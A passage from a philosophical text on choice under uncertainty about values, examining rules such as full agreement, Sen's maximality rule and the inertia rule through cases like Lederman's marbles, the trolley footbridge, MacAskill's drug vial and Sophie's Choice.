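The permissive view also has trouble with gambles that each involve only one kind of good. Lederman (2024), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, imagines Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks. She values each extra marble as much as the last, and each extra matchstick too, but has no settled rate of exchange between them. In one bet on a coin, she loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails, for an average gain of zero. In another bet on the same coin, she loses two marbles on heads and wins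 four on tails, for an average gain of one marble. She should clearly prefer the marble bet. But whether the coin lands heads or tails, she can't rank the two bets' results, because doing so would require weighing marbles against matchsticks. A rule that compares the bets only state by state would therefore let her take the matchstick bet.

### A gamble with no better outcome

Suppose the father also has a house to dispose of. Giving it to Anna scores 10 by need and 0 by desert, and giving it to Beth scores 0 by need and 10 by desert. Selling it and dividing the proceeds after taxes and fees scores 4 by both standards. He could also toss a fair coin to decide which of them gets the house. The toss has an expected value of 5 by both standards, so the intersection of the two expected-value orderings ranks it above the sale. But the intersection ranks neither outcome of the toss against the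 sale, because each outcome is better than the sale by one standard and worse by the other.

This conflicts with an axiom from Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*:

Negative Dominance: if gamble f is better than gamble g, then some possible outcome of f is better than some possible outcome of g.

For complete rankings, the axiom is hardly controversial. If no outcome of f is better than any outcome of g, then f's best outcome is no better than g's worst, so f cannot be the better gamble. The sugar case doesn't violate the axiom, because Anna's cheque with the bonus is better than Anna's cheque without it, even though the two come up on opposite sides of the coin.

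Lederman defends the axiom by asking what could explain a preference that violates it. Mira cannot decide between keeping what she has, trading two marbles for four matchsticks, and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. If somebody offers her a coin toss between the two trades, the expected values favor accepting. But she has no taste for coin tosses as such, and she will end up with one of two trades that she does not prefer to what she has.

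The conflict remains even if we give up the idea that only expected values matter, because three weaker assumptions also imply that the toss for the house is better than the sale. The first is that an outcome is better if it scores higher by one standard and no lower by the other. The second is that a gamble whose outcomes differ by only one standard is exactly as good as its average. The third is Independence. The following argument adapts Lederman's proof to the house.

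A gamble with a one-third chance of (−8, 4) and a two-thirds chance of (10, 4) has an average outcome of (4, 4). So does a gamble with a one-third chance of (4, −8) and a two-thirds chance of (4, 10). The outcomes within each gamble differ on only one standard, so each gamble is as good as the sale. By Independence, a fair coin toss between the two gambles is also as good as the sale. The middle column of the table shows that toss, and the last column shows it with two of its outcomes improved.

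| Probability | As good as the sale | Improved |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | (−8, 4) | (−8, 10) |
| 1/3 | (10, 4) | (10, 4) |
| 1/6 | (4, −8) | (10, −8) |
| 1/3 | (4, 10) | (4, 10) |

The improved gamble is better than the sale. Half of its probability falls on (−8, 10) and (4, 10), which both score 10 by desert and average (0, 10). The other half falls on (10, 4) and (10, −8), which both score 10 by need and average (10, 0). By Independence again, the improved gamble is exactly as good as a fair toss between (0, 10) and (10, 0), which is the toss for the house. So the toss is better than the sale, and Negative Dominance fails.

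Lederman proves similar results for agents who are risk-averse or value each extra unit less than the last, and for agents who accept some trades between the standards. A defender of incomplete rankings must therefore give up Negative Dominance or Independence, unless the gaps in the ranking are of an unusual kind.

### What to give up

Lederman shows that one can keep both Negative Dominance and stochastic dominance by weakening Independence. On this theory, a gamble is as good as its average only if the agent can rank all its outcomes against each other. A toss between (10, 10) and (0, 0) is then as good as (5, 5), but the toss for the house need not be as good as its average. But the theory also implies that two gambles can each be exactly as good as the sale while a coin toss between them isn't. Lederman admits that he has no explanation for why Independence should fail in this way, since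 the failure doesn't come from risk aversion, the usual reason for rejecting Independence.

Another solution is to admit more functions. Suppose one of them gives 1 to any outcome that scores at least 4 by both standards and 0 to everything else. It gives the sale 1 and the toss 0, so the toss is no longer better in the intersection. Lederman proves that a set containing enough such functions satisfies both Independence and Negative Dominance. But an agent who uses such a set no longer treats a gamble that varies by one standard as equal to its average. The extra functions are also views about how need and desert combine, so a father who thinks that only one of the two standards is correct has no reason to include them.

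Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance instead. They accuse it of an "overall-ranking fetish", because it takes account only of how outcomes rank overall, not of the considerations that make them better or worse. Their example is a choice between two pay packages. One offers $160,000 a year and 35 days of vacation. The other is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values both money and vacation in proportion to their amount should prefer the sure package, even if she cannot rank it against either possible outcome of the gamble. Since the sure package is the preferred one, a liking for gambles cannot explain the preference.

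*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) treats the conflict as evidence against incomplete rankings altogether. In its example, two people will each live as an artist or a banker, and the two lives are incomparable. In the first lottery, a coin decides which of them gets which life. In the second, both become slightly better-off artists on heads, and both become bankers on tails. The second lottery is better for each person, because the chance of being a banker is still one half and the artist's life is better. But however the coin lands, the second lottery's outcome is not better than having one artist and one banker.

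If the artist's life scores (10, 4), the improved version (11, 5) and the banker's life (4, 10), then an artist and a banker total (14, 14), two improved artists total (22, 10) and two bankers total (8, 20). An even lottery between the two matching pairs averages (15, 15), so it is better than (14, 14) by expected value, although neither of its outcomes is better than (14, 14). Anyone who thinks that a lottery is better if it is better for everyone must therefore reject either Negative Dominance or the claim that the lives are incomparable. Tarsney and colleagues think that believers in incomparability would most naturally reject Negative Dominance, especially if they understand incomparability as indeterminacy between complete rankings.

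That description comes close to the father's uncertainty. He thinks that one of his standards is correct. If it is need, giving the house to Anna is better than selling it, and if it is desert, giving it to Beth is better than selling it. Either way, the toss has an outcome that is better than the sale, but he doesn't know which one. Negative Dominance fails in the intersection even though it holds on every ordering behind it, so the axiom has little appeal for him.

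This is harder for Ashraf to give up, because he does not think that a complete ranking lies behind the gaps in his own. Lederman makes a similar point about people who hold that betterness itself is incomplete, but he doubts that the puzzle is strong evidence against their view. The value of gambles may be less orderly than the value of outcomes, just as a casino bet is harder to value than a bundle of dollar bills.

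### Tossing a coin to escape a veto

A full-agreement rule permits different choices depending on whether the options are compared by expected value or state by state. If the father's default is to post the right envelope, the inertia rule lets him switch to the left one when expected values are compared, but requires him to keep the right one when each state is compared separately. The strict version requires the left envelope by expected value and permits neither envelope state by state. The right envelope is maximal, and so permitted by Sen's rule, only if the comparison is made state by state.

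In the house example, the expected-value version has an odd result. Suppose the default is to sell. The inertia rule forbids the father to give the house to Anna, because desert counts against it, or to Beth, because need does. But it lets him toss a coin between them. Once the coin has landed, he must again choose between selling the house and giving it to one particular daughter. If selling is still the default, the rule forbids him to give it to her, whichever daughter won. He can avoid this only by making the result binding before he tosses.

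The expected-value version also loses the guarantee that made full agreement look safe, which was that no permitted move can be a loss by the correct standard if that standard is admissible. With the toss, if need is correct and Beth wins, the father gets 0 when selling would have given him 4. To keep the guarantee, he would have to demand agreement in every state as well as on every standard, but that would forbid most sensible risks even to someone with no doubts about values. For example, a man certain that only need matters could not give up a default worth 0 for a 99 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 1.

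## Cases in which full agreement forbids every action

The man who could not accept a 99 per cent chance of gaining 100 had only one standard of value. Most people take several standards seriously, and each one they add may lead a full-agreement rule to forbid more actions. On some menus the strict version forbids every action, including the default, and the inertia rule forbids every change. This can happen for several reasons, some much harder to avoid than others.

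### Opposed prohibitions

Tarsney considers a woman on a footbridge who can stop a runaway trolley from killing several people only by pushing a large man into its path. She divides her credence equally between utilitarianism, which requires her to push him if that saves more people than it kills, and a Kantian theory, which forbids killing an innocent person as a means to an end. If she will do only what both theories permit, she can neither push the man, which the Kantian theory forbids, nor leave him alone, which utilitarianism forbids. But she cannot avoid doing one or the other, because delaying her decision also leaves him alone.

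MacAskill and colleagues generally call an option permissible on a theory only if the theory ranks nothing above it. When the theories have complete rankings, requiring an option to be permissible on every theory is the same as the strict version of full agreement.

If the woman's default is to do nothing, the inertia rule requires her to leave the man alone, however many people are on the track. In one of Tarsney's variations, the trolley is about to crash into a nuclear reactor and kill 10,000 people. Utilitarianism ranks pushing above not pushing whether two people or 10,000 would die, and the Kantian theory ranks them the other way, so the pair stays unranked. Under the inertia rule, she must let the 10,000 die unless the Kantian theory includes an exception for catastrophes.

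Conflicts like this are common for anyone with some credence in utilitarianism. Most theories leave people free to do as they like in much of daily life, but Tarsney points out that utilitarianism requires a particular option in nearly every choice. Whenever another theory forbids the option that maximises utility, no option is permissible under both.

MacAskill and colleagues describe a man, Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain that utilitarianism is correct, but he has a small credence in an absolutist theory on which no consequences can justify lying. They add that a real person in his position should also have some credence in a theory on which it is absolutely wrong to let the ten die. They think that in every choice, each option is infinitely wrong according to some theory that deserves at least a little credence. They worry that expected choiceworthiness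 is undefined when infinite values appear on both sides. The problem is just as serious for a rule that gives every theory a veto, because the rule would then forbid every option.

A compromise may not help either. In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) imagines a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug to treat a man called Greg and two chimpanzees. The whole vial would cure either Greg or both chimpanzees. If she splits it, Greg recovers almost completely and the chimpanzees recover halfway. She thinks chimpanzees' welfare is equally likely to have no moral value or the same moral value as human welfare.

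| Option | Chimpanzees do not count | Chimpanzees count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vial to Greg | 100 | 100 |
| Split the vial | 99 | 199 |
| Whole vial to the chimpanzees | 0 | 200 |

The top-right entry in MacAskill's table is 0, but Greg's cure should be worth 100 on either view. The options rank in the same order with either figure.

The first view permits Susan only to give the whole vial to Greg, and the second permits her only to give it all to the chimpanzees. Both forbid splitting it, because the split scores one point below the best option on each view. Yet the split averages 149 across the two views, while each alternative averages 100, and MacAskill thinks it would be morally reckless to choose anything else. Susan also has the common scale that uncertain agents usually lack, since both views value Greg's cure equally. A rule that requires every theory's permission makes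 no use of this information. It excludes all three options, including the sensible one, splitting, which is the only option that both views forbid.

### One reversed ordering

Susan's two views rank her three options in opposite orders, so every pair is unranked. The same happens in the five-option example if the agent admits a fourth ordering, v4, whose scores are the negatives of v1's.

| Option | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 |
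|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (do nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 6 | 2 | 2 | −6 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| C | 5 | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

v1 has no ties, so v4 reverses all ten of its comparisons and leaves every pair unranked. A previously ranked above N, but it scores 6 points lower than N on v4. No option is optimal, so the strict version forbids all five. The inertia rule blocks every move from N and would block every move from any other default, including the move from C to A, which is an improvement on v1, v2 and v3.

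All five options are now maximal. They are also all V-admissible, because a mixture with half its weight on v1 and half on v4 gives every option a score of 0, so all five tie for best. C and D pass Levi's test only because of this mixture, because on every other mixture of the four orderings, each scores lower than some other option. If the agent left out mixtures, A would come first on v1, B on v2 and v3, and N on v4, while C and D would come first on none.

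Any ordering that puts N strictly first, such as a principle against interfering in other people's affairs, would also keep the agent at N. But v1 and v4 together keep the agent at the default, whatever it is. The agent can recover the old ranking only by dropping v4.

Two respectable views can rank the options on a particular menu in opposite orders, as Susan's do. Full agreement can therefore fail to rank any options even if the father has no reason to admit v4, the standard that money should go to whichever daughter needs it less. Suppose a government is choosing among policies that differ only in how far they raise a country's population, and each increase adds to total welfare but lowers the average. Someone who values total welfare ranks the policies from the largest population to the smallest, and someone who values average welfare ranks them in the opposite order. An agent who admits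 both standards cannot rank any policy above another.

### Certainty that no theory objects

Excluding an ordering like v4 altogether is also harder than it looks, for a reason that Tarsney gives in his dissertation. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Dominance favours x over y only if the agent has no credence at all in any theory that ranks y higher.
2. A rational agent gives every proposition a credence above 0 and below 1, except for a narrow class of truths, such as those of logic, and their denials.
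3. Substantive moral comparisons do not belong to that class.
4. Therefore a rational agent can never strictly apply dominance to a substantive moral comparison.

Premise 2 is known as regularity. Tarsney applies it even to the claim that not torturing babies for fun is at least as good as torturing them. Most people would say they are certain of this. He replies that ordinary moral beliefs could be radically wrong, just as ordinary beliefs about the world could. Even if the claim follows from the concept of goodness, people make mistakes about concepts.

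MacAskill and colleagues use similar reasoning to defend a small credence in absolutism. On the standard understanding, having a credence of 0 in a theory means being certain that no evidence could change one's mind about it. But some possible evidence should change one's mind. For example, all of one's intellectual peers might accept the theory after long reflection, or God might announce that it is true. MacAskill and colleagues also reject an infinitesimal credence, which is greater than 0 but smaller than any ordinary positive number, because it seems overconfident to assign one to a view that Kant arguably held.

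Regularity is the most disputable premise, and Tarsney says that defending it would take him well beyond his project. He has better evidence for a weaker claim, that people should have substantial doubts about many moral questions. Thoughtful people still disagree after centuries of argument, and many societies accepted slavery and the exposure of infants. When people in psychological experiments give a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the answer to a factual question, the answer falls outside it far more than a tenth of the time. This evidence gives good reason for doubt about eating meat or duties to the distant poor, but little reason to take seriously the view that torturing babies is better than leaving them alone. Without regularity, full agreement can still settle questions that nobody finds difficult, but it rarely settles the contested ones on which an uncertain agent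 wants help.

Regularity requires an agent to give some credence to every possible theory. If all theories with positive credence must agree, Sen's intersection rule settles almost nothing. The inertia rule, which forbids changing course without full agreement, then forbids a torturer to stop, because the torturer must give some credence to a theory on which stopping is worse.

Tarsney holds that when people should follow a dominance argument, it is because the argument approximates a more general way of reasoning, such as maximising expected value. The approximation is good when any theory that disagrees is very improbable. Widespread agreement among plausible theories is therefore a sign that a recommendation is robust, and an agent can often rely on that agreement without knowing the correct general theory.

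That supports acting when theories agree, but not forbidding action when they disagree, because a very improbable theory barely changes an expected value unless its stakes are enormous.

A defender of full agreement could reply that not every theory with positive credence is admissible, since an agent can set aside very improbable theories without being certain that they are false. This is reasonable, but the agent then needs a credence threshold, and agreement among the remaining orderings no longer guarantees that a move is an improvement. The reply also doesn't help with an ordering like the average view of welfare, which is too plausible to set aside.

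### Infectious incomparability

A theory can also block agreement by leaving some options unranked. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish mild from radical versions of such theories. On a mild version, becoming an outstanding clarinettist is better than becoming a mediocre philosopher, but becoming an excellent clarinettist can't be ranked against becoming an excellent philosopher. On a radical version, two kinds of value can never be traded off, so an option that is better on one and worse on the other can't be compared with the alternative.

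One way to handle these gaps is the coherent completion account. A coherent completion of a theory fills in its gaps while keeping every comparison already in the theory. If the theory measures how much better one option is than another, the completion gives each option a number. Once a completion is chosen for each theory, an option's expected choiceworthiness is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the agent's credence in the theory. One option is more appropriate than another, meaning that a rational and morally conscientious agent would prefer it, exactly when it has higher expected choiceworthiness whichever coherent completions are chosen.

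This approach uses credences to settle disagreements between theories and requires full agreement only among the possible ways of filling a theory's gaps. One option ranks above another only if it does so however the gaps are filled. If incomparability is mild, most pairs of options are still ranked, and MacAskill and colleagues accept that some are not. Radical incomparability leaves many more pairs unranked.

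In their example, an agent can save a hundred lives, prevent a different person's headache, or do nothing. She has 99.99 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 0.01 per cent in a view on which different people's welfare can't be compared, so that one option is better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. On this second view, saving the lives and preventing the headache are both better than doing nothing, but neither is at least as good as the other. The table shows two completions of this view, and the last two columns give the expected choiceworthiness, to the nearest whole number, when each is combined with utilitarianism.

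| Option | Utilitarianism | First completion | Second completion | Expected with first | Expected with second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a hundred lives | 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 1 | 100,999,900 | 999,900 |
| Prevent the headache | 1 | 1 | 1 trillion | 1 | 100,000,001 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the second completion, preventing the headache has about a hundred times the expected choiceworthiness of saving the lives, so the two are unranked. In general, the headache comes out ahead whenever its lead over the lives, d, satisfies

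0.0001 × d > 0.9999 × 999,999,

which means a lead of roughly 10 billion. Nothing in the view limits d. If the agent's credence in it were a thousand times smaller, a lead about a thousand times larger would have the same effect. Any positive credence is therefore enough, which is why MacAskill calls the incomparability infectious.

Doing nothing still scores below both saving the hundred people and preventing the headache on every completion. If doing nothing is the default, the inertia rule permits either action. But if the agent has already set out to prevent the headache, the rule requires her to continue and let the hundred people die.

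Most real choices are worse than this one, because almost every option harms or might harm somebody. MacAskill points out in his thesis that, on the standard way of calculating expectations, a single possible outcome that raises one of two incomparable values and lowers the other leaves the whole comparison undefined, even if the agent does not expect that outcome.

MacAskill also shows that the infection comes from the sizes of the gaps between scores. Suppose completions supplied only an order, and the agent combined the theories by a voting method that gives each theory votes in proportion to her credence in it. In a choice between telling the truth and telling a grave lie, a theory with no ranking of its own could affect the result only if her credence in it was above 50 per cent. But he sees no good reason to exclude completions that include these sizes, since utilitarianism, for example,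 holds that saving a billion lives is enormously better than letting them be lost.

MacAskill and colleagues reply by limiting how large the scores can be. They argue that if welfare is incomparable within a theory, there is no reason to assume that the theory's completions are on the same scale as utilitarianism. The agent should instead rescale each set of scores so that every set has the same variance, the average squared distance from the set's mean.

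Dividing the utilitarian scores by a million gives about 1 for the lives and 0 for the other two options. The mean is then about 1/3 and the variance about 2/9. The completion most hostile to saving the lives gives 1 to the headache, slightly more than 0 to the lives, and 0 to doing nothing, so it has nearly the same mean and variance. On utilitarianism, the lives now lead by about 1, and on the hostile completion they trail by about 1. Their expected lead is

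0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 1 = 0.9998.

Since this is the least favourable completion, saving the lives is more appropriate on all of them.

The calculation is correct, but the reply depends on the agent having little credence in the incomparabilist view. If her credence in it is 60 per cent, the lives trail by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on the hostile completion, and the pair is unranked again. Relying on low credence may be acceptable for a view as implausible as this one, but it would be less acceptable for an agent who is fairly sure that some values can't be traded off and still wants to save a hundred people before treating a headache.

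The result also changes with the menu. Suppose the agent could instead save 100 million other people, which is worth a trillion on the original utilitarian scale. After rescaling, that option scores 1 and saving the hundred scores only a millionth. A completion of the incomparabilist view can still give 1 to the headache and almost nothing to everything else, with the same variance. Saving the hundred then scores about 0.000001 more than the headache under the utilitarian completion but 0.0001 less under the other, so the two are unranked although neither option has changed. This doesn't affect the choice on this menu, because saving 100 million people is better than both. It would matter if the agent measured variance over all conceivable options instead of the ones she has, since very large stakes elsewhere would shrink the utilitarian differences in every ordinary choice in the same way.

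MacAskill and colleagues report a further objection from Tarsney, which concerns two theories. One is a utilitarian theory that values only pleasure, and the other values both pleasure and beauty but treats the two as incomparable. Surely pleasure should matter equally on both theories, yet treating the theories as incomparable with each other gives up that agreement. MacAskill and colleagues are not convinced that this is a mistake, but they suggest avoiding it by equalising the variances of pleasure and beauty within the second theory. This gives pleasure and beauty a rate of exchange, though according to that theory they have none, so the agent gets a ranking by acting on a complete theory that she doesn't believe.

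MacAskill's thesis proposes instead that the agent deal with each theory's gaps before combining the theories. The incomparabilist view ranks neither the lives nor the headache higher, so it permits both options. Utilitarianism permits only saving the lives. When the agent combines these verdicts, nothing in the incomparabilist view counts against the utilitarian preference. Saving the lives is also the only option that both theories permit, so a rule that requires every theory's permission does better here than one that requires every theory to rank an option first.

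MacAskill accepts that, under his solution, an agent's choices may form a cycle across different pairs of options. A rule that requires every theory's permission can forbid every option in a single set. In his example, a leader is choosing among three population policies, and each of three theories forbids a different one, so the rule forbids all three.

### Unknown consequences

Tarsney first uses each theory's own methods for handling uncertain facts, such as calculating expected utility, and only then applies dominance. This assumes that those methods produce an answer. Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that they often don't, even for an agent with a single standard of value. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of $7,500. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bed nets, and by one estimate saves a young child's life for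 about $4,500. Bed nets look far better for anyone who wants to do the most good. But preventing child deaths might raise the future population, or lower it as parents choose to have fewer children, and either change could be good or bad in the long run. Even a minute effect on the risk of human extinction could outweigh all the direct benefits. Mogensen thinks the evidence is too poor to justify exact probabilities, and that a reasonable set of probabilities will include some on which granting wishes has the higher expected value. He admits that he cannot prove this and relies on its intuitive force. If he is right, neither charity is better than the other on every probability in the set.

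The disagreement here is over facts, as in Bewley's theory, since every probability in the set comes with the same measure of value. Doubts about values can add to it, because it is also unclear whether a larger population is good in itself. Under the inertia rule, a donor who already gives to either Make-A-Wish or bed nets may not switch to the other. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, agree that people who judge actions by all their consequences should often consider themselves clueless about which option is best. They propose that such people set aside the consequences they are clueless about. The direct benefits of the bed nets would then count again, but the donor would be ignoring effects that may be much larger.

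### Forbidding everything and permitting everything

Mogensen concludes that the donor may give to either charity. He uses the maximality rule, which is Sen's rule with probabilities in place of value orderings. This rule permits both gifts because neither charity is better than the other. The strict version of full agreement forbids both, because it requires the chosen charity to be at least as good as the other, and neither is.

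Suppose that no option on a menu is better than any other, so that every pair is either tied or unranked. Sen's rule then permits every option. The strict version does too if all the pairs are tied, but a single unranked pair makes it forbid every option. Since no option is better than another, all of them are maximal, and if even one were optimal, Theorem 5.3 would make them all optimal. They would then all be tied, so there could be no unranked pair.

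This covers the footbridge, Susan's vial and the five options with v4. The symmetry is only partial when some option is better than another. In the case of the hundred lives and the headache, Sen's rule forbids the agent to do nothing, while the strict version forbids every option, including doing nothing. Neither rule helps her choose between the lives and the headache.

Replacing full agreement with Sen's rule therefore removes the paralysis but adds no guidance. Paralysis is the more obvious fault, but it isn't clearly worse than a lack of guidance. If Tarsney is right about regularity, and every theory with positive credence is admissible, full agreement absurdly forbids both torturing babies for fun and refraining from it, while Sen's rule permits both.

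## Choosing among options that nothing beats

On a finite menu, Sen's rule always permits at least one option, and the philosopher Akshath Jitendranath thinks this is its main fault. In *Optimization and Beyond*, he defines a hard choice as one in which no option is rationally justified, and argues that an agent faces one whenever a gap in the ranking leaves no best option. For an agent who chooses from the intersection, this gives the same result as the strict version of full agreement. His critique of Sen therefore also supports the strict version, though he doesn't present it that way.

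### Sophie's Choice

Jitendranath first appeals to the case of Sophie, who is imprisoned with her two children in a Nazi concentration camp. A guard tells her that only one child will live and that she must choose which. Intuitively, the two outcomes are unranked, so both are maximal, and Sen's rule justifies her choice whichever child she saves. By Jitendranath's definition, Sophie then does not face a hard choice. He finds this so implausible that he counts it as a reason to reject the rule.

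But Sophie's situation would be just as terrible if her ranking had no gap. Suppose she judged the two deaths exactly equally bad. Both options would then be optimal, and Jitendranath accepts that an agent with an optimal option has a justified choice. Her situation would still be terrible because she would lose a child whatever she did. An option can be permissible and still tragic, because calling it permissible means only that the agent makes no mistake in taking it.

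In William Styron's novel, which made the case famous, both children will die if Sophie refuses to choose. Refusing is then worse than saving either child, so Sen's rule forbids it and permits the other two options. On Jitendranath's account, none of the three is justified, so it doesn't distinguish saving a child from letting both die. He could reply that Sophie has good reason not to refuse but no justification for saving one child in particular. But she can avoid refusing only by saving one child in particular.

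### Adding an option

Jitendranath also gives a more formal argument with two premises. The first is that hard choices exist. The second, which he calls Existence of Reasons for Choice, is that adding an easily compared option can't make a choice hard. More exactly, if a menu is not a hard choice, and choosing between a new option y and any option justified on that menu is not hard either, then the menu with y added is not a hard choice.

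He illustrates this with a doctor who has concluded from the evidence that a patient has tuberculosis. A nurse asks whether it might be COVID-19 instead. If the doctor can decide between the two diagnoses, she still has a justified one.

He then proves by induction that both premises can't be true if every maximal option is justified:

1. On a menu with one option, nothing is better than that option, so it is maximal and therefore justified.
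2. On a menu with two options, they can't each be better than the other, so at least one is maximal. No pair is a hard choice.
3. Add a third option to a pair. The pair wasn't a hard choice, and neither is any choice between the new option and one of the old ones. By the premise about adding options, the menu of three is not a hard choice.
4. The same step leads from three options to four, and so on. No finite menu is a hard choice, which contradicts the premise that hard choices exist.

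The proof is correct, but it is longer than necessary for the intersection. The intersection has no cycles, so Theorem 5.2 already guarantees a maximal option on every finite menu. Sen's rule therefore excludes hard choices without needing the premise about adding options, which matters only for rankings with cycles. Sen's rule thus conflicts directly with the claim that on some menus no option is justified.

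Jitendranath supports this claim with cases like Sophie's. He adds that a theory of choice should be able to analyse hard choices whether or not any exist, and that denying them by assumption begs the question. But Sen doesn't have to assume that there are no hard choices, because this follows from his rule. Given how Jitendranath defines "hard", assuming that hard choices exist begs the question against Sen just as much.

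### What makes a choice hard

Jitendranath's *Hard choices* (2024) moves directly from the claim that an agent cannot go for the best to the claim that she faces a hard choice. He also relies on Ruth Chang's remark that reasons "run out" in hard choices, failing in some sense to determine what to do. But reasons that fail to single out one option can still justify several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and they don't seem equally good. She may agonise for months, but it would be strange to tell her that she has no justification for entering either profession.

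Chang thinks that when a person's existing reasons don't settle a choice, the person can create a new reason by committing to an option, and so doesn't have to act without one. Hsieh (2007), in *Is Incomparability a Problem for Anyone?*, argues that a choice between incomparable options can be justified without adding a new kind of reason. His argument is meant to satisfy people who think that what one ought to choose depends entirely on how the options compare.

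Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, allows that there may be situations in which no choice is permissible, but denies that incomparability creates them. He distinguishes between the choices that preferences permit, those they require, and the one a person actually makes. If someone takes a banana when she could have had an apple, we can infer that her preferences permitted the banana, but not that they ruled out the apple. We may need something else, such as habit or how the fruit was displayed, to explain why she took the banana. Similarly, Sen's rule can justify saving either child without explaining why Sophie saved the one she did.

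Jitendranath also answers Sen's use of Buridan's ass, from which Sen drew the moral that "only an ass will wait for optimization". Jitendranath replies that the threat of starvation gives the donkey a reason to rank the two haystacks as equal, which makes both of them optimal. This doesn't follow, because knowing that starving is worse than either stack doesn't help the donkey compare the stacks with each other. If the threat had made the stacks equal, adding a mouthful to the left one would make it better than the right. But a donkey that couldn't compare the original stacks probably still couldn't compare them after that addition.

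His other reply is that when new information could let the agent rank the options, the agent should look for it. He imagines a doctor with COVID-19 patients and no proven treatment. The doctor can't rank prescribing a drug cocktail that might damage the heart against withholding it. Jitendranath thinks the doctor should inquire further instead of treating the two options as equally good. But the patients go without the drugs during the inquiry, so inquiring first amounts to withholding them.

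If an agent ranks a above b, b above c, and c above a, Jitendranath thinks she may justifiably choose any of the three. So, surprisingly, his account gives her a justified choice when every option is worse than another, but none when she can't rank two options. His argument for this uses a principle he calls κ (kappa): if x is permissible on a menu, and y is permissible when x is the only alternative, then y is permissible when added to the menu. Sen's rule violates κ, and this violation leads to a more serious objection to the rule than Sophie's Choice does.

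### Losing through a sequence of swaps

Suppose the father can send money to Anna by cheque, send it to her through an agent who takes a fee, or send it to Beth. He has set aside bare equality and scores the options by need and desert.

| Option | Need | Desert |
|---|---|---|
| A-plus (Anna, by cheque) | 6 | 3 |
| A (Anna, less a fee) | 5 | 2 |
| B (Beth) | 2 | 6 |

A-plus is better than A by both standards, and B is unranked against either option. Sen's rule permits B when the only alternative is A-plus, and permits A when the only alternative is B. By κ, A should then be permissible when all three are available, but Sen's rule forbids it because A-plus is better. Forbidding A is clearly the right result for a single menu.

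The trouble starts when the father makes the choices one at a time. He has arranged to send the cheque to Anna. Someone offers to redirect the money to Beth, and he agrees, as Sen's rule permits. Then the agent offers, for a fee, to send it to Anna after all, and he agrees again. He has exchanged A-plus for A and lost a point by each standard.

His loss resembles a money pump, a series of offers that exploits a flaw in someone's preferences. According to Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the victim pays for something he could have kept for free, even though he knew in advance what choices he would face. Sami Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), distinguishes forcing pumps, where the agent's preferences require choices that lead to a loss, from non-forcing pumps, where they only permit them. Sen's rule is vulnerable only to non-forcing pumps, since the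 father could have kept A-plus. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that such arguments always rest on substantive assumptions, which may be false. Here the assumption is that the father considers each offer on its own and forgets what he gave up.

Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, discusses a similar puzzle from Brian Hedden. A woman can't rank a safari against a scuba-diving holiday, and adding $50 of spending money to either one wouldn't make her prefer it. On Monday she puts $50 in either the safari box or the scuba box. On Tuesday she chooses a box to keep. If she puts the money with the safari and then takes the scuba holiday, she gets scuba without the $50, when she could have had both. But on Tuesday, scuba alone is unranked against the safari with $50, so Sen's rule permits her to take it.

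Bradley finds it irrational to forgo the money in this way. He also thinks preferences can have gaps, so he denies that being maximal is enough to make an option permissible. Hedden seems to accept that taking the box without the money is rational. It does seem odd to blame her on Tuesday for a choice that would be fine if somebody else had placed the money.

### Remembering and planning

One solution is for the agent to remember what he has passed up and never accept anything worse. The father may still swap A-plus for B, but he must then refuse A. Adam Elga objects that past choices should make no difference to what it is rational to do now. Under this rule, if two people with the same values both hold B and are offered A, only the one who used to have A-plus must refuse.

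Bradley answers by separating choosing from picking. An agent chooses by preference as far as preferences allow, and previous decisions help only in picking among the maximal options that remain. He compares this to a policy of regular exercise. There may be no strong reason to exercise on a particular Tuesday, but the policy has benefits, and it can break a deadlock when nothing weighs against it.

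For an agent who is uncertain about values, this policy has a drawback that does not show up in the holiday puzzle. By the standard of need, the father's mistake was the first swap, which took him from 6 to 2. The second swap would bring him back to 5, but he must refuse it because he remembers A-plus. The policy prevents a result that is worse than A-plus by both standards, but if need is the correct standard, it also stops him from undoing most of the damage. If he has since found good reason to think that need is correct, he should pay the fee for the second swap.

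Another solution is to plan ahead. If the father foresees both offers, he can compare whole plans. Keeping the cheque gives (6, 3), one swap gives (2, 6), and two swaps give (5, 2). The plan with two swaps is worse than keeping the cheque, so Sen's rule, applied to plans, forbids it. The father must then stick to his plan at the second offer, although his ranking does not favour B over A. Planning also does not help with offers he could not have foreseen.

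Some philosophers suggest that the agent should adopt one of the admissible orderings and follow it from then on. If the father sends the money to Beth because he has settled on desert, he will refuse A at the next step. But he has learned nothing about whether desert is the correct standard, so settling on it would make him more confident than he has reason to be. Bradley notes that this approach also excludes compromises that rank near the top of every ordering but first on none.

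### Refusing both halves of a good bargain

The inertia rule prevents the loss without requiring memory, foresight or a change of mind. If the father's default is A-plus, he must refuse B because it scores lower by need, so he never reaches the second swap. More generally, every move the rule permits leaves each score at least as high as before, so no sequence of permitted moves can lower a score.

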